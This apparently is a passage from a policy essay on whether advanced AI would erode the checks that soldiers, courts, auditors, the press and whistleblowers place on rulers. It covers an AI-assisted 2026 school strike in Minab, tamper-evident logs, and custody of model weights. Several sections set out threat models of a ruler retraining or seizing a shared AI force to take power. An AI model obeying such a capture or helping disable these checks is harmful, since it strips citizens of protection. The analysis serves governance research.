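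It can also be hard to tell which orders are lawful. Yoon still maintains that the constitution allowed him to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to remove him, whereas a machine would have had minutes to decide. The order to drag lawmakers out was easier to judge, because the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law. Developers could train a system to refuse clearly unlawful orders like this one, even if it left disputed declarations to the courts.

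However, identical machines would share the same weaknesses. If their training to refuse had a 5 percent chance of failing in a particular crisis, a ruler would have a 5 percent chance of gaining the whole force at once. A ruler who could retrain the machines beforehand wouldn't have to depend on that chance. Forethought therefore recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent developers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Rival security forces make it harder to turn every weapon in the country against the government, and separately built systems would do the same while also protecting the public from the ruler.

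## Courts, legislatures, auditors and the press

Many people restrain a government without ever having to refuse an order to shoot. Auditors check accounts, reporters publish what they learn, and judges and legislators decide what should follow. They depend on insiders for information and, because they don't command troops, on other officials to carry out their decisions.

### From discovery to enforcement

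The Watergate scandal shows the usual sequence. In July 1973 Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, told a Senate committee that President Richard Nixon secretly recorded his conversations. The hearings were televised, so the whole country learned of the tapes. When a special prosecutor demanded them, Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, and the next official in line carried out the order. Public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, who took the case to the Supreme Court. In July 1974 the court ruled 8–0 that Nixon had to hand over the tapes. He complied, and resigned about two weeks later.

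The misconduct had to pass through discovery, publication, judgment and enforcement before it cost Nixon the presidency. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of a penalty is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

Raising the chance of discovery to 95 percent increases the total to 33 percent. But if the government also reduces the chance of publication to 10 percent, the total falls below 5 percent. This total is part of *p* in the decision rule, so a ruler can weaken the threat by blocking whichever step is easiest to block. (Some penalties skip a step. A court can order compensation in a case that no newspaper covers.)

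Courts are weakest at enforcing their rulings. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, despite a federal court's order to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to protect the students so they could attend. A court that rules against a president has no comparable force behind it, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. In South Korea, the votes of the Assembly and the court removed Yoon only because soldiers, police and officials accepted them.

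### What audits achieve

The best evidence on these checks comes from Brazil, where the federal comptroller began selecting municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. Auditors spent a week or two examining how each municipality had used federal money, then sent their report to prosecutors and published it.

Some municipalities came up in the lottery more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent and made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, about 20 percent more likely. Avis and colleagues then fitted a model of how mayors weigh the risks of stealing, and concluded that most of the reduction came from legal and other consequences unrelated to elections. This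 explanation depends on the model, unlike the 8 percent estimate, which comes from the lottery.

Elections also mattered. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared mayors with equally bad audits, some published before the 2004 election and some after. For mayors with two reported violations, publication before the vote reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station. Publishing the audits had more effect than the leaflets in Dunning and colleagues' trials, perhaps because radio reached everyone at once and rival candidates could use the findings in their campaigns.

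Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In randomly chosen villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from about 4 percent to certainty and told the villagers in advance. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's reported spending. The promise of an audit reduced the share of reported spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent.

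In other villages, Olken tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers, inviting hundreds of them to meetings where project officials explained their spending. Some also received anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference, because it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which accounted for most of the spending. Workers know whether they were paid and have a personal reason to complain, but few people can tell how much gravel is under a road.

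Even when an audit was certain, however, about a fifth of the money still went missing. Auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which is rarely enough to convict anyone. In the audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice that an audit of the accounts was less likely to catch.

The benefits of audits may fade if officials know when the auditors are coming. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) examines municipal audits in Puerto Rico, which were more predictable than Brazil's audits by lottery. Audits published just before an election reduced corruption in the short term, but later audits found as much corruption in those municipalities as elsewhere.

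In all these experiments, a higher level of government checked a lower one. Brazil's comptroller could send findings about a mayor to federal police whom the mayor didn't control. An auditor who investigates a president has no higher government to turn to, so the results probably overstate what audits can do at the national level.

### Reporters and civil servants

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and kept signed receipts and videos. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used these unusual records to compare the bribes. The owner of a television channel typically received about 100 times as much as a politician, and judges received slightly less than politicians.

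McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the check Montesinos feared most. The station owners were also rich, which made them expensive to bribe regardless of how much harm they could do. But later events support the inference. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel outside his control, broadcast a leaked video of Montesinos bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months.

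Newspapers may also make governments more responsive to ordinary needs. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, public food distribution rose by 1 percent in a state with median newspaper circulation and by about 2.3 percent in a state at the 75th percentile. States with more newspaper readers may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the audit lotteries.

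Reporters often depend on civil servants, who can leak documents, resign in public or work slowly on a policy they oppose. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) found signs of slower or less careful work in the US government. They followed the same procurement officers through changes of president, and cost overruns were larger when an officer's party was out of power. They attribute this to low morale rather than deliberate sabotage.

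Their result also shows that officials who can delay an illegal order can delay a lawful policy that voters chose. An elected government therefore has a legitimate reason to want more obedient staff, and a government that intends to break the law can give the same reason.

### When software makes the decision

Bullock and colleagues list the automation of officials' discretion as one of the main ways advanced AI could upset the balance between state and citizen. They also expect a shift toward "system-level" bureaucracy, in which software handles individual cases and the people who design it make the important choices. In a welfare office, for example, a caseworker might notice that a rule makes no sense for a particular family and look for an exception. If software decides the case, the family gets an exception only if a designer anticipated the situation.

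Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can go wrong, though it used simple software rather than AI. Welfare staff had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year between people's tax records and the income they had reported. The automated system, introduced in 2015 and 2016, eventually began about 20,000 investigations a week. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks, including while on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong.

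Some insiders did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the method was producing false debts. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The department didn't appeal, the rulings weren't made public, and the scheme continued. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case before the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

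In this case, discovery of the errors and even judgment came early, but secrecy kept both from having much effect. Removing staff would have made the errors harder to discover, but keeping the staff was not enough.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, identify three difficulties with delegating public decisions to AI. Officials may be unable to tell how a system reached a decision, citizens may have no clear way to challenge it, and an agency that has lost its human experts may be unable to go back to human decision-making. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, participants read descriptions of humans or AI handling taxes, welfare and bail. People who read about efficient AI services trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When the description highlighted one of the three difficulties, both trust and the sense of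 control fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to short descriptions, so it can't show whether people would notice these difficulties in a service they used.

AI can also help auditors, but someone still has to act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a system that looked for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the cases.

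### Logs that an independent body can read

An AI system could be easier to audit than a human official. It can record every instruction, the data it used and the action it took. An auditor with the same version of the system could also rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, to see whether the decision changes. An auditor can't reliably do this with a human caseworker, who may remember the original case.

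For this to work, the agency must be unable to edit the log. One method adds to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that a later change breaks the chain. An outside body also needs its own copy of the latest code, or the agency could rewrite the whole chain. The log must include orders from senior officials as well as routine requests, but it can't capture a conversation in which a minister tells an engineer what to type.

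Random checks work well for common abuses. If a system decides 1 percent of cases unlawfully, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random is almost certain to find at least one. But if only one instruction in a million is illegal, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. To find a rare order, such as a request to monitor a particular judge, auditors need to know where to look, and they often learn that from an insider. They could use AI to read the entire log, but then they would have to trust that AI.

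Secrecy is the other obstacle. A government can classify even a perfect log, and the public would then learn less from it than from one official willing to talk. The law would have to let a court, legislature or auditor read the log without the agency's permission and publish at least its conclusions. Governments resist this most in military matters.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are about 175 or more.

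On March 5, Reuters reported that investigators in an initial military inquiry considered US forces likely responsible for the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the US was responsible, which contradicted President Donald Trump's suggestion that Iran could be to blame. Central Command, which ran the war, had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated them for a decade (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). A July letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites reporting that one analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019.

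The role of AI is much less clear. The Pentagon was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. In March, sources told Semafor that people had caused the error (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the review's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. By that summary, AI was one of several contributing causes, which is a weaker claim than the article's headline.

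Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts could all be true. People left a wrong entry in the database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and reviewers may have trusted the recommendation too much. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from assumptions nobody challenged and that AI could speed up this kind of error.

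The companies and the military have all commented on responsibility, but have said little about this particular decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that a human always makes the final decision (Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026). Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role at Minab because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

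Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in the strike. Aliran also quotes him as saying that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic couldn't see how its model was used, it could not have independently checked that use. The government stated in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*.

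A human approval may also mean very little. The US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. But according to the July letter, the Minab target came from a list prepared before the war, so the reviewers may have had weeks. Nobody outside the investigation knows how long they spent on it or whether they looked at a recent image, but a complete log could show both.

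The Pentagon also had fewer people to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

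### Why the findings remained unpublished

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and required further examination. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

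A draft defense bill in the Senate would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). In July more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to ask for an unclassified account within a week, but they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own because they were in the minority.

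In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3. Crust News relays that the report had been nearly finished for months. In Brazil, audits released before an election hurt corrupt mayors more than audits released after it, so politicians have a reason to delay bad news. But American voters already knew the Pentagon report's main findings from the press, which limited what the delay could hide. By November 26 the Pentagon still hadn't published the report.

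In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion is compatible with the database error, since someone can aim accurately at a school after mistaking it for a military building. The mission's report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

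Discovery therefore worked far better than the later steps. It worked largely because officials spoke to reporters without permission. If software had selected, checked and approved the targets, fewer people could have given interviews or leaked information, and the complete record might have existed only on the Pentagon's computers.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

Employees are also an important source of information about private companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent.

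A secret is also harder to keep when many employees know it. If each of 500 people who know about a crime independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent. If only 10 people know, it is less than 10 percent. If an AI company or ministry automated most of its work, each remaining person would have to be much more willing to report a crime for it to be as likely to come out.

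California passed the best-known American law on the subject, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

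The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who saw an agency use a model to follow journalists might therefore fall outside the new protection. California's general whistleblower law could still apply if the engineer reasonably believed that the activity was illegal.

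Federal law separately protects employees of defense contractors who report illegality, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety connected with a contract. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. The law has an exception for intelligence agencies, and it doesn't permit employees to give classified information to the press. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend protection to AI workers nationwide and prevent employers from using contracts to waive it.

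Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report violations of the AI Act. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so someone who reported an unlawful AI system in a recruitment firm would have clearer protection than someone who reported one in an army.

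## Whether citizens would keep influence if every form of leverage weakened

When one group loses leverage, others usually keep theirs. Oil money can free a ruler from taxpayers but not from soldiers, and a country that ends the draft still needs workers. Advanced AI could weaken all of these groups together. Several writers have argued that citizens would then lose most of their influence, even if the constitution still promised it to them. Their argument has three premises:

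1. Governments respond to citizens largely because they need their cooperation.
2. Advanced AI would remove many of these needs at about the same time.
3. Formal rights decay when the people who hold them can't make anyone respect them.

If all three premises are true, citizens would keep their influence only while those in control chose to let them. They might still live well, like the voters in Hadshar's scenario who are content with state handouts. The first premise allows for exceptions and fails only if habit, law or conscience would be enough to keep most governments responsive.

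### Four versions of the argument

In his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length have reversed before, as democracy did in ancient Greece. Drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson, Garfinkel suggests that industrialization helped democracy spread by changing what elites had to fear. Workers in cities could organize, which made it more dangerous to refuse them the vote. Granting it also became less threatening, because a factory is harder to divide up than farmland and educated workers make its owner richer.

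Automation would reverse both effects. Elites could ignore strikes, and they would have more to lose from elections if voters without jobs demanded a large share of their wealth. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, assuming that people and states still exist. One reader replied that some trends this long have lasted, and suggested an estimate closer to 50% until someone had counted how many did.

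Boix is more hopeful about rich countries. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. Richer people mind taxes less, and politicians who fear losing office have a reason to help voters harmed by automation. He expects more trouble in poorer countries, which could lose their factories to automated plants in rich ones and have little money to compensate the workers.

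This mechanism assumes that politicians still answer to voters, and Boix worries that the owners of AI could buy influence. The richest 0.01 percent of American households supplied 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. His income threshold also looks less secure than it did in 2007, because in 2020 V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary, which was well above the threshold, as a democracy.

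Von Knebel separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they lasted. They lasted partly because they tended to grow richer than their rivals, win more of their wars and handle information better than central planners. If AI invented, fought and processed information equally well for any government, these advantages could shrink. A democracy might then lose ground to foreign autocracies even if its citizens were still powerful at home. Von Knebel thinks the information advantage is the most likely to disappear, although censorship may leave an autocrat's AI with misleading data.

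In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without a coup and even if each AI system did what its designers intended. Companies and ministries might replace people one job at a time because AI did the work better. The effects could then reinforce each other. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. AI would also give the state more influence over their culture, which could make it harder for them to organize. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

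The claim that citizens would lose influence permanently is much stronger than the claim that they would lose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. Citizens who could still vote to take back ministries their country had handed to AI would not qualify. Hadshar told Qureshi that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because rival powers conquered or outcompeted them. A single dominant power would have no such rivals, and if there were several powers, AI might enforce a deal between them indefinitely.

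These writers also differ on how fast democracy could decline. Garfinkel has centuries in mind, Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, and von Knebel allows for either gradual or sudden change. Slow change gives elections time to work, and Boix expects them to stabilize a democracy only if the shock isn't too abrupt or large. But a sudden seizure of power is easier to recognize. South Koreans rushed to the National Assembly when their president declared martial law, but a smaller step, such as a ministry renewing a software contract, wouldn't prompt that response.

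### When the channels fail together

Accountability channels reinforce each other. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why people with money and guns obey judges who have only gavels, a question he takes from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson. Part of the answer is that an official who defied a judge would expect soldiers, colleagues and voters to resist. If a president replaced the soldiers and colleagues with obedient machines, the official would have less reason to comply with the same ruling.

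Suppose the courts, the civil service, the army and the press can each stop a ruler from taking absolute power, and each independently fails 30 percent of the time. The chance that all four fail is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8%

Now suppose all four rely on the same AI system, and there is a 20 percent chance that the ruler takes control of it and disables them together. If that doesn't happen, each fails independently 12.5 percent of the time. Each check still fails 30 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is

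0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ = 20%

That is about 25 times as high, and a researcher who studied each check separately would see no difference. A fifth check that relied on the same system would barely help, but an independent one that also failed 30 percent of the time would reduce the overall failure rate to 6 percent.

The common cause could also be cheap machine labor, which would make strikes and tax boycotts less damaging to a government and reduce its need for soldiers. But these changes may not happen at the same time, which is a problem for the second premise. Electricians and soldiers might keep their leverage for years after programmers had lost theirs, and could use it to protect everyone's rights if they wanted to.

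Some human work might also survive full automation. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods, such as concerts, are "human-intrinsic," meaning that people value them because humans provide them. If people spent enough on such goods, workers would still have incomes that governments could tax. But a ruler can survive a musicians' strike much more easily than a power cut, so this work would preserve less leverage than its share of the economy might suggest.

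### People who already depend on others

Governments help many people whose labor they don't need. Most pensioners can't strike, yet public pensions cost the average OECD country roughly 8 percent of national output. Children and many disabled people also receive schooling, care or money without doing paid work.

One reply is that these groups depend on other people's leverage. Pensioners vote, and children and disabled people have relatives who vote and work. Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old, and disability benefits because anyone can have an accident. Employers had reasons to accept the welfare state because, as Boix notes, they benefited from a healthy, trained workforce. He expects AI firms that hire few people to be less willing to support broad public spending.

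Foreign aid gives a rough idea of what people receive when they have neither votes nor working relatives in the country that pays. Rich countries spend less than half a percent of their national income on it, although many recipients are far poorer than pensioners in those countries. The comparison with pensioners isn't exact, because taxpayers feel closer to their compatriots and many pensioners paid contributions for decades. Still, it suggests that people without leverage would receive some help out of concern for them, but much less than people with leverage do.

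The objection shows that people can keep influence without working, provided that elections still decide who governs. But we can't infer from it what would happen if almost everyone became dependent at once, because few working relatives would be left to bargain for them.

### Constitutions that enforce themselves

Rights may also last because people expect each other to defend them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. That depends on whether citizens can coordinate. To explain why coordination is difficult, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts with a society of one ruler and two citizens.

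Suppose the ruler takes 4 units of income from the first citizen. Resisting costs each citizen 1, and the ruler falls only if both resist. The first citizen won't resist alone, and the second has lost nothing, so the ruler keeps the money. But suppose both citizens believe they must resist when the ruler breaks a constitutional rule, and each knows that someone who stays out this time can't expect help next time. The ruler then has good reason to leave them both alone.

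In a large country, citizens also can't easily see what the government has done to other people. A village that loses its clinic may not know whether other villages have lost theirs. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that elections help solve this problem. Everyone can see that a ruler has canceled a scheduled election, so the cancellation can serve as a signal to revolt. Election results also show people how many others are dissatisfied.

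Some evidence suggests that public signals matter. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* finds that protests after an election are more likely, and last longer, when international observers have criticized it. Observers are probably most critical of the worst elections, which might provoke protests anyway, so their reports may not be the whole cause.

Expectations like these could outlast the economic conditions in which they formed. An official who thinks everyone else will defend the election result has reason to defend it too, even if the economy no longer needs most voters. So the third premise is too strong if it means that rights must disappear soon after economic leverage does.

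But the expectations matter only if someone can act on them. In Fearon's 2006 draft, the ruler falls if at least *k* of *n* citizens protest. If automated police could defeat a protest of any size, *k* would in effect be larger than *n*. Protesting would be pointless, and the ruler would have no reason to hold an election or to leave after losing one. The constitution could still restrain the ruler if the engineers who controlled the automated police were willing to defend it.

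AI could also make the bargain behind a constitution harder to sustain. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a durable constitution must lower the stakes of politics as well as help citizens coordinate. The stakes would rise if winning an election gave the winner command of an AI workforce. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, explain that some constitutional protections exist to make each group better off inside the democratic bargain than outside it. A group that controlled advanced AI might do so well outside the bargain that no acceptable protection would be enough to keep it in.

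The early United States shows that a constitution can be stable without protecting everyone. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Plantation owners depended on the labor of enslaved people but could force them to work, so being needed didn't win enslaved people rights. The first premise therefore needs a qualification, because being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need.

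Most constitutions have also been less durable than the American one. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half last less than twenty years. A country can replace its constitution and remain democratic, as France did in 1958, so this figure doesn't measure how often democracies fail.

Gradual change is harder to resist than a canceled election. Fearon writes that elected rulers often ban an opponent, buy a media outlet or pad some vote totals, and no single step is large enough to start a revolt. In 2006 he gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example. A government that automated one office at a time might not give people a clear signal to resist either. Self-enforcement is therefore a serious objection to predictions of sudden collapse but a weaker one to predictions of slow decline.

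### Decent rulers and cheap concessions

A ruler who needed nobody might still care about people, and abundance would reduce the share of output needed to provide for them. Suppose a good life for everyone takes 20 units of output in an economy that produces 100. If output grows tenfold and the amount needed stays the same, that share falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. Under the decision rule, even a faint threat of unrest could justify such a small sacrifice, and a ruler with a mild sense of duty might make it without any threat.

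That is a good reason to doubt that people would become poor, but not that they would lose influence. A rich ruler can fund pensions at little cost, but he could lose everything in a vote that removes him, however rich the country is. Von Knebel suggests that elites might provide basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf states do now, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would have popular support.

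Groups have lost political power without losing everything. British aristocrats once dominated Parliament, and many of their descendants still own large estates. As their power declined, the aristocrats kept land, money and connections, which they could use to defend what remained. Citizens who had lost their jobs and owned no share of the machines would be in a weaker position.

Relying on decent rulers also means relying on their successors. If each new ruler has a 90 percent chance of being decent, the chance that ten in a row are decent is 35 percent. People without leverage might have to wait for a better ruler, while voters can replace a bad one. Fearon adds that when competition is fierce, almost any faction can come to believe it is right to keep its opponents out of power, so even well-meaning leaders may not give up power.

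If concessions are easy to make, citizens may do better to ask for a part in decisions than for a promise of money. The cut to Alaska's oil dividend shows how weak such a promise can be. Levinson suggests that rules about who decides tend to become more firmly established than rules about what they must decide. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, similarly feared that written rights alone would be mere "parchment barriers" and trusted the Constitution's division of power more.

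### AI agents working for citizens

Citizens could use AI too. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks for its user, could read an entire government budget, detect impossible turnout at a polling station, challenge a wrongful benefits decision or find other people with the same complaint. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that self-government has always been short of "citizen-hours," and that automation could relieve the shortage. Athenian citizens had time for politics partly because enslaved people did much of the work, and machines might give everyone that time.

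Agents could be especially useful against gradual abuses. If thousands of them compared local vote counts with official totals, small frauds in many places could become a single public scandal. Hadshar told Qureshi that tools like these might make the majority much more powerful than in the past, but warned that they could also help people coordinate a coup. Boix, though, writing in 2021, found little evidence that earlier digital tools had helped opposition movements democratize autocracies.

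If everyone can speak through AI, their messages may also carry less information. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that AI-amplified campaigns could drown out people's real preferences and make it harder for institutions to tell what the public wants. A mayor who receives 10,000 handwritten letters knows that thousands of people care enough to write. If an AI agent can write a convincing letter in seconds, all 10,000 might come from one person. Officials could require proof of identity, but that would make it easier to punish critics.

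Helping citizens organize also doesn't restore the damage they can do to a ruler. Suppose AI agents double the chance of a successful boycott from 20 to 40 percent, while automation reduces the loss it would cause the ruler from 100 to 20. The expected loss falls from 20 to 8, so the threat is weaker even though citizens are better organized. An agent that wins a lawsuit still needs officials to obey the judge, and an agent that runs on a company's computers works only as long as the company allows it.

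Agents would therefore help most while citizens still had votes, jobs and working courts, and could use that time to put protections in place. Irwin and colleagues apply this reasoning to token taxes, urging governments to pass them before losing the incentive to look after their citizens.

### How much history can prove

The evidence in this debate comes from a short and disputed history. Industry, mass armies, education and ideas about equality spread in the same two centuries as democracy, so researchers struggle to separate their effects. Countries also imitated each other, so each democracy can't be counted as an independent test. Von Knebel acknowledges that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalize.

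Theories that explain democracy by economic conditions do not easily account for what happened at the end of the Cold War. Fearon notes that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third in 1989 to almost half in 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Income and inequality change too slowly to explain a rise that fast. Fearon thinks it more likely that people saw others successfully demand democracy and followed their example. If example and shared ideas can produce that many transitions, automation might not remove the main reasons governments respond to citizens.

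But the crowds of 1989 also relied on soldiers and police not crushing them, a form of leverage that automation could remove. In East Germany that October, security forces stood aside as about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Soviet Union did not send troops to save its allies. The evidence weakens the claim that democracy depends on workers' economic value more than it weakens the claim that democracy depends on rulers being unable to crush everyone who resists.

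The causes of democracy are uncertain, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. Garfinkel's estimate of four in five is a guess based on one long and unusual history. The safety of rich democracies in Boix's data is also limited evidence, because those countries still needed most of their adults to work.

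## Who should hold advanced AI and what could hold them to account

In 1989 soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the soldiers' work, only the people who controlled the machines, or the machines themselves, could refuse. The number of people able to refuse would depend on how a country divided the four parts of custody: the weights, the computers, the training and the authority to instruct the machines.

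### Four ways to divide custody

A country could run a single government project, regulate private firms, have its ministries buy from several competing suppliers, or split custody between bodies that can each block the others. In 2026 the United States had a mixture, in which lightly regulated private firms competed to supply the government.

| Arrangement | Weights | Computers | Training | Instructions |
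|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single government project | Government | Government | Government | Head of government or a ministry |
| Regulated private firms | Each firm | Firms and cloud companies | Each firm | Customers, within the firm's terms |
| Several suppliers to government | Each supplier, with some copies on government servers | Government or cloud companies | Each supplier | Ministries |
| Split custody | Encrypted, with several bodies holding parts of the key | A separate operator, perhaps abroad | A body that doesn't use the AI | Ministries, with outside approval for grave orders |

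A single project would be the easiest to capture, because everyone in it would answer to the head of government and no supplier could refuse an order. Courts, legislators and voters could object, but the project might run the police and offices that carry out court rulings. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless they must to reduce other risks.

Private custody could fail citizens if a firm became too powerful for the state to regulate, or if the state bullied the firm into obedience. If one supplier refused an order, a government with several suppliers could take it to another. Split custody, in which each custodian has a veto, would prevent that, but the custodians might collude, deadlock, or give up their vetoes in an emergency and never get them back.

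After the Second World War, Congress gave American nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1948 President Harry Truman rejected the military's request for custody. But in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine bombs to the Air Force, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile. Bombs in civilian custody were of little use against a surprise attack, and officials could make the same argument for giving the military custody of advanced AI.

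### The case for government custody

The best argument for government custody is that citizens have rights against a government that they don't have against a company. In the United States, for example, the First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for their opinions, but it doesn't bind private firms. Voters can also remove the officials in charge of a public project, but not a company's chief executive.

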